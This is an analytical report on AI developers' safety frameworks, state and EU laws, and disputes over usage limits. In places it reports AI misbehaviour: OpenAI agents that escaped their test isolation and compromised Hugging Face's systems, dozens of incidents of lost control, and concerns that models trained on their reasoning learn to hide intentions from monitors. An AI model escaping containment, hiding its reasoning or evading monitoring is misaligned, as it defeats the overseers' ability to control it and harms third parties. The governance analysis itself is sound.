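For each threshold, Anthropic's policy sets out what the company plans to do by itself and what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones, including classifiers, vetted access and weight security | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
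| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers too |
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
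| Automated research in key fields | Complete ambitious security projects, log and analyze all critical AI development, assess alignment, improve internal attack testing and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that covers users backed by leading states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

The two columns differ most for the most dangerous capabilities. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, though it doesn't guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting. For novel weapons, its recommendation would probably require security around SL4, a level on the research organization RAND's scale that assumes highly capable state hackers. Anthropic's own plan includes only protections at least as strong as its current ones, and Mowshowitz points out that in August those were still not intended to stop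 nation-states. Anthropic could therefore cross the novel-weapons threshold, carry out its plan in full and still fall short of what it recommends.

The misalignment threshold works differently because models have already reached it. Anthropic says it applies to Mythos 5.1 and some earlier models, which people rely on heavily and which have access to sensitive systems and some ability to act covertly. Anthropic's own plan then mainly requires the company to describe the situation.

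If Anthropic crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready, version 3.4 does not generally require it to stop. The company must explain in a Risk Report whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. It promises to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, although it says it would strongly consider a pause in others. The recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

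### What doubling the rate of progress means

Anthropic will consider a model to have crossed the automated-research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. For example, if those employees cost $1 billion a year, a model that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would qualify. A model that could do everything except the work of the most senior researchers would not qualify, however cheap it was.

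A dramatic acceleration of AI progress would also cross the threshold. Anthropic defines this as double the normal rate, which is a larger change than it sounds because progress compounds. In the company's example, a developer in a normal year uses three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these give a ninefold increase in what Anthropic calls effective scale. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

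9 × 9 = 81

The yearly gain rises from 9 times to 81 times, not 18. Effective scale would double about every 1.9 months instead of every 3.8 months.

We can see from the same numbers why Anthropic warns against confusing this with doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose AI speeds up work on algorithms but doesn't increase the supply of chips. Computing power still triples, so better algorithms have to provide the remaining factor of 27. They provide a factor of 3 in a normal year, so researchers would have to make three years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

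Anthropic attaches further conditions. The new rate must be double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly be responsible for much of the increase, in a way that makes still greater acceleration likely.

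In July, Anthropic also specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI only maintains the pace of progress when it would otherwise have slowed. Suppose effective scale has been growing ninefold a year and would now grow only threefold without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold increase is two threefold increases in a row, without crossing the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may simply continue at its present pace, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. AI could therefore do a large share of the company's research without crossing the threshold, as long as other obstacles held back the overall pace and AI could not replace all the researchers.

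Anthropic regards the doubling as an early warning. In the worst case it describes, advances in AI research speed up further research, producing a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase within a year. At the normal rate of ninefold a year, the same increase would take about 3 to 10.5 years.

### How Anthropic judged itself in August 2026

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The 186-page August report covered the company's models and practices as of July 15.

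Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold for automated research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production systems, which made research significantly faster but not twice as fast. Anthropic also ran an internal test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that its staff had already solved. Mythos 5 found the cause for 50.3% of the problems and Model 2 for 62.8%. The company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

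Those figures support the conclusion that full replacement had not yet happened, but they are weak evidence of how far away it is. Anthropic chose the 85% mark and had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. The test for acceleration also depends on interpretation. On the company's index of general capability, its Mythos models were several months ahead of the trend. Anthropic believed that AI had not caused that jump, so the jump did not count toward the threshold. Someone who read the same chart but disagreed about the cause could have reached a different conclusion.

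METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had already examined this kind of reasoning in its review of the previous Risk Report, from February. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. The conclusion could still have been right, and METR's later tests of Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's assessment of that model. But a company can pass its own threshold test with an argument that a well-informed outsider finds inadequate.

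In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Its main argument was that its models probably cannot do much harm secretly, because they are poor at disguising their actions and at complex reasoning that they don't write down. Monitoring would therefore probably detect any serious plot.

The report itself gave reasons to doubt this. Anthropic does not want its training to reward models for how their written reasoning looks, because the models could learn to hide bad intentions. But it found that it had accidentally exposed this reasoning to the reward calculation in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mowshowitz also questions whether the company would notice a serious problem. Anthropic's evaluations had given a model unintended internet access 141,006 times, and the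 company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

Anthropic wrote that its argument probably still justified "very low" but that it chose "low" because it was less certain than before. Mowshowitz, who knows of no strict definition of these ratings, would have been inclined to choose "medium". The choice has little direct effect because the policy doesn't require a new safeguard or a pause when a rating goes up.

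Anthropic did give numbers for novel biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that a given well-resourced group would attempt to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and the highest give 1 in 500. The report's overall range, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, corresponds to ten such groups.

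The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest, and the disagreement is as much about human behavior as about the model. Mowshowitz thinks the figures for attempts and accidental use are too low, and points out that even 2% per decade would make this an extremely important risk. Better tests of Claude would not resolve that dispute. Anthropic rated the overall biological risk as low but not negligible, and concluded that the benefits of continuing to develop AI outweighed the risks. Because Anthropic makes money from that development, its conclusion needs more outside scrutiny than a test score does.

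### Which stages OpenAI and Google DeepMind control

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. As written, this goes further than Anthropic's current policy because a halt is the default. However, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones.

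Astra was the first real test of the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, and it required monitoring wherever the model acted as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed the Critical designation.

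According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements and went ahead in the meantime, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, but did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

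The framework's weak point is the word "sufficiently". The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version better organized than the earlier one and welcomed its attention to misalignment during internal deployment. It objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's earlier rule was simpler. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". OpenAI decided what counted as medium under that rule too, but the rule clearly barred the release of any model it rated higher.

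Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, the company required an adequate safety case, a structured argument that risks are acceptably low, before it released a model that had reached one of these levels. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployment. The requirement applied at deployment, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold also applies during training. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presented some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that these measures would do little for society unless other developers adopted them too.

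### Telling a promise from a goal

Here, a promise counts as binding if a reader could identify a situation in which the company would have broken it. The examples below come from Anthropic's policy and its Frontier Safety Roadmap, where the company publishes its safety goals.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding promise | Keep protections against known biological weapons at least as strong as today's | Weakening those protections |
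| Goal | Keep central records of all critical AI development by January 1, 2027 | Nothing, though Anthropic has to report whether it met the goal |
| Recommendation | Every leading developer should be able to withstand attackers backed by states | Nothing |
| Reporting duty | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Publishing late or not at all, however safe the models are |

The word "will" does not reliably indicate a firm commitment. Anthropic writes that it "will" achieve comprehensive monitoring of its AI development by the time it reaches the automated-research threshold. According to a footnote, the company's column only summarizes plans from elsewhere. The monitoring plan comes from the Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic expressly calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic therefore has considerable freedom to depart from the plan, and it thinks its models could plausibly reach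 the threshold as soon as early 2027.

Anthropic's record on these goals is mixed. It met one early by building an automated system to look for ways around its biological-weapons classifiers. The system won 23 of 24 comparisons with the best human entries in Anthropic's bounty program and tied the other. Anthropic postponed an experimental security project from May to September 2026, then described the work as broadly achieved, although it had put little effort into the matching physical security. In October it retired its main alignment goal while it considered a replacement. None of this broke a promise, and the public could follow the changes because Anthropic recorded them. Letting the public follow such changes is the main benefit of a published goal.

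Some commitments let a company change a safeguard if it reports the change. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits either to keep its practice in line with that description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. An outsider who finds that a safeguard is gone therefore can't conclude that Anthropic broke its commitment until the next report comes out and doesn't mention the change. The duty to obtain outside review of a Risk Report applies automatically only when both the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much of the public version that readers can't properly judge its conclusions.

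OpenAI's monitoring rule from August is much more specific. If its system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies a trigger, a deadline and an action, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But it is an internal procedure that OpenAI described in a blog post, and only the company can see whether its staff follow it.

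It also helps to check which document contains a promise. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its safety practices, including some that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic similarly has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. The two Anthropic documents share some thresholds, so a sentence about crossing one may describe a legal obligation, a voluntary promise or both.

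## Who can enforce, change or set aside each kind of promise

A usage restriction is an agreement between the developer that sets it and the customer that accepts it, so either may be able to sue the other over it. A developer makes its training and release commitments to the public, and nobody outside the company can enforce them unless a law or contract adopts them.

| Who | Power over a usage restriction | Power over a training or release commitment |
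|---|---|---|
| Developer's executives | Write it, grant exceptions, suspend violators | Judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether to go ahead |
| Developer's board | Can overrule executives, but rarely deals with individual customers | Approves changes to the policy at Anthropic; can reverse a release decision at OpenAI |
| Customer | Accepts the terms, negotiates them or buys elsewhere | None, unless its own contract contains the promise |
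| Cloud intermediary | Adds its own terms and can cut off access | Can decline to offer a model, but has no say over training |
| Court | Can enforce the contract if one of the parties sues | Little, unless a law makes the promise enforceable or the company misled people about it |
| Regulator | Can punish a harmful use that breaks the law, whatever the contract allows | Can penalize some broken promises in California and, in the European Union, restrict a model |

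An ordinary acceptable-use policy does not oblige the developer to enforce it. The developer can overlook a violation, grant an exception or rewrite the policy, usually without anyone else's agreement, although tightening a negotiated contract requires the customer's consent.

People harmed by a violation have much less power. Suppose an employer has Claude rank job applicants without the qualified human reviewer that Anthropic's policy requires, and a good candidate misses out on the job. The employer has broken its agreement with Anthropic, but the candidate is not a party to it. American contract law generally lets an outsider sue only if the parties intended to give outsiders that right, and commercial terms often expressly deny it. The candidate may have a claim against the employer under discrimination law, but can't make Anthropic close the employer's account.

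The limits on Claude Gov work the same way. If an agency used the model for mass surveillance of Americans, the people under surveillance might have constitutional claims against the government, but they probably couldn't sue for breach of Anthropic's contract. If Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed to drop the limit, those people would have no say and might never find out. The government can also pressure a supplier that refuses to drop a limit, for example through supply-chain statutes or the Defense Production Act.

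### Who decides at Anthropic

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, make most decisions under it. Under version 3.4, they approve each Risk Report, decide whether its assessment is adequate and settle any development or deployment plans that follow from it. Anthropic then sends the report and their decisions to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can choose a majority of the company's directors. The board and the Trust therefore usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it.

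The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets unclear passages, receives reports of possible breaches and reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, to check that they are consistent with it. Giving one person all these roles is efficient, and the officer probably knows the policy better than anyone else, but it means that few decisions require the agreement of someone with a different view.

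The main exception concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already pose. If several rivals already sell models that can help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic could argue that one more adds little risk. When such an argument is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic also judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

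This is a real check because either body can refuse. But it applies only if someone first decides that marginal risk played a major role, and the policy doesn't specify who. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will probably decide, because they review the report before the board does. GovAI suggested a simpler rule, that the board must approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level, whatever the argument for it.

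The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them but must consult the Trust. The Trust therefore can't veto a change, although it can influence the board through the directors it chooses. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

Anthropic has used this procedure often. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight, and others reduced it. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewer. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see the unredacted reports. Version 3.4 guarantees that access to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and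 the sensitivity of some information.

Employees can help with enforcement because they can see things that outsiders can't. They can report a possible breach anonymously, and they can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who reported the breach from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

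Outside reviewers have limited influence, mainly because the executives have usually made their decision by the time the reviewers comment. A review is automatic only for a heavily redacted report on a model past the automated-research threshold, though the Trust can also ask for one. In the standard process, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. A critical review could embarrass the company and persuade it to change course, but the reviewer can't block a release. Anthropic says it will try to move toward completing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

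About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That check could show that a Risk Report was late, but not that its conclusion was wrong.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models and safeguards under the Preparedness Framework and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which can accept or reject them. The board can reverse the leadership's decision. This process differs from Anthropic's, but at both companies everyone who can stop a release belongs to the company or its governing bodies.

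### When a competitor's conduct changes the promise

A developer that stops training or releasing models while its rivals continue may lose customers without making the world much safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written clauses that qualify their promises in this situation, and these clauses can matter more than the promises.

According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. The second version greatly widened this narrow exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic promised to put significant effort into persuading the US government to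 act. GovAI points out that the wider exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, even though the company gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding.

The current policy reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if its rivals were careless. It now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them in certain circumstances, which Anthropic sets out in Appendix A:

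- If it has developed, or is about to develop, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay its own models of this kind until it does.
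- If it has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two clauses leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors all develop models past the threshold, and two of the competitors have excellent safeguards while the third has almost none. The first clause doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because it depends on all three competitors. One careless company is therefore enough to release Anthropic from any duty to delay, even though restraint by the others might be most valuable in this situation or, by Anthropic's reasoning, most futile.

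Anthropic may also be unable to tell whether it has a lead or whether its rivals are safe, because companies keep their most capable models and many of their security measures private. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies and will have to use its judgement. In August 2026, it concluded that it hadn't reached the automated-research threshold, so neither of the clauses requiring a delay was likely to bind it yet.

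OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, a provision that resembles Anthropic's old clause. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders could check the public acknowledgement most easily. OpenAI would judge the other conditions itself, and "more protective" is a low standard if the rival has hardly any protection.

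Both approaches have drawbacks. A clause like OpenAI's gives a company that wants to proceed a reason to argue that its model adds little risk, even when it adds a lot. GovAI made this point about Anthropic's old clause and concluded that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and then invoking the exception. But a company that departs from a strong default has to explain why, whereas under Appendix A, an outsider who thinks Anthropic should have paused has to show that the conditions for a delay were met.

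### What SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU rules add

Legislators have begun to turn parts of these frameworks into legal duties for developers of the most capable models, through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
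| RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025; the European Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026 |

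Illinois has also enacted a law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, so a member of the public who spots a breach has to persuade the attorney general to act.

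The developer still writes most of the standard it has to meet. SB 53 sets no level of risk at which training or release must stop, and a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe this as a deliberate bargain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions, but it requires them to disclose the evidence and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. This should help legislators write better rules later, but it does much less to constrain a company that writes a lenient framework and follows it.

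Developers can also choose which document contains a promise. If Anthropic puts a promise in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy but not in its Frontier Compliance Framework, the attorney general would have a harder time using SB 53 to enforce it. Anthropic could still face legal trouble for a misleading public statement about the promise.

The incident rules have a high threshold too. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The state said the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott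 Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks the veto was a mistake.

SB 53 also does not protect every employee who reports a danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law's main protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers a problem may have to rely on a company policy like Anthropic's, which is open to all staff but can be changed by Anthropic.

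The EU's rules come closer to a legal limit on release. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Signatories agree to develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They set their own criteria, but the European Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

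The fines also differ greatly. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A $1 million penalty would be small compared with what such a company would earn by releasing a model a few weeks earlier, so SB 53 probably depends more on publicity and the prospect of litigation than on its fines.

CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development with what they call "speed limits". If passed, it would go further than SB 53, which leaves the pace of development to the companies. The federal government can already restrict some models through export controls.

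### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments are voluntary and originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

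| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet to check compliance |

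The public will be able to tell whether a company has announced a roadmap on time, and should be able to find out whether it has hired an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor has achieved anything. Stan notes that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline and release several models before its auditor reported on any of them.

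For companies that already have safety teams and frameworks, the outside auditor and the board committee are probably the most useful parts. Anthropic's own policy requires outside review of its Risk Reports only in narrow cases, so a standing auditor with good access could learn more than the policy guarantees, but the deadlines do not let the auditor delay a release. The accord currently has no legal force, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give it some.

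### Alleged breaches and what the companies replied

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported some breaches. It had completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area had not been designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work, and replaced the specific safety margin with a more general requirement. These changes may have been sensible, and the public might never have heard of the lapses without Anthropic's review. But in two of these cases the company responded to a missed requirement partly by relaxing it, which a customer who breaks a usage policy can't do.

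In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. If a framework is voluntary, the company's reading of an ambiguous sentence is effectively final. Under SB 53, a judge could reject that reading, but only if the attorney general brought a case.

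California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but removed safeguards for experiments, broke its own internal policies and missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

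The state still has to prove these allegations, some of which rest on what OpenAI told investigators. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's claim that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

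On August 26, before the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised parts of its research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. It said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. It also said the incident had not affected customer data or its services. OpenAI presumably meant its own customers, because Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of Hugging Face's customers' datasets.

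California's approach could make public safety promises enforceable even where SB 53 doesn't apply. If the state can show that OpenAI's statements misled people, it doesn't need a contract with the company or a framework that forbids this kind of test. That gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

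The civil penalties may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted another way, such as by the number of people a misleading statement reached, the total could be far larger. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order to stop the practices and remove the danger to the public. Such an order could give a judge continuing power over how OpenAI tests its models, a power that OpenAI's customers don't have under a usage policy.

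## How usage restrictions have held against customers and the Pentagon

A developer can loosen a usage restriction by publishing a new policy, and OpenAI and Google have both done this for military work. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned all "military and warfare" uses, even helping an army office with its paperwork. The company replaced the ban with a narrower rule against using its services to harm people, for example by developing or using weapons. The change allowed such paperwork, and OpenAI said it would also allow national security work that fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

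In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google then promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed both promises from its AI Principles in February 2025. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote at the time that democracies should lead the development of AI. Google had made the promises publicly, not in a contract, so nobody had a contract to enforce when it withdrew them.

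In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Google would have found it awkward to accept that work under their old rules, though neither cited revenue as a reason for changing them.

Some companies have enforced their terms at a cost. In August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September, its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft relied on its own business records and did not read the customer's files, so it might not have acted without the newspaper's reporting. According to *The Guardian*,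 the intelligence unit moved its data off Microsoft's European servers within days of the first story and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if they were more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other places where it doesn't sell Claude. The ban applied wherever those companies operated. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The barred companies could still use Chinese models, many of which anyone can download.

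Microsoft and Anthropic could act alone in these cases because they controlled access to the service and could afford to lose the customers. The Pentagon was a much harder test because Anthropic had no technical control over its use of Claude, and the Pentagon could damage Anthropic's business with everyone else.

### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

At first, the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's restrictions as a security problem. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the restrictions were in force. It then awarded the company its two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025. A month later, Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

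The dispute began that fall, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, exempting Anthropic would have meant making an exception to his order.

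Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, from December to early March. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if Claude was the wrong product for it.

Two incidents later became important in court. At a meeting on December 4, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it as a demand for "an approval role" in military operations. In the second incident, during a military operation overseas, an unnamed Anthropic executive asked one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about the use of Claude. The evidence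 doesn't show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or the model's reliability. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic staff. By their account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called their concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies.

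As an alternative, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president make companies prioritize orders needed for national defense. The Pentagon would have declared Anthropic essential to national security and compelled it to supply Claude without the restrictions. No court has decided whether the Act allows the government to rewrite a supplier's terms. The order would have been easy to carry out because Anthropic's two limits on Claude Gov were only written terms, so the company would not have had to retrain the model. The government did not use the Act, but the threat hurt the government later because Hegseth had described the same product as both essential and too dangerous to keep.

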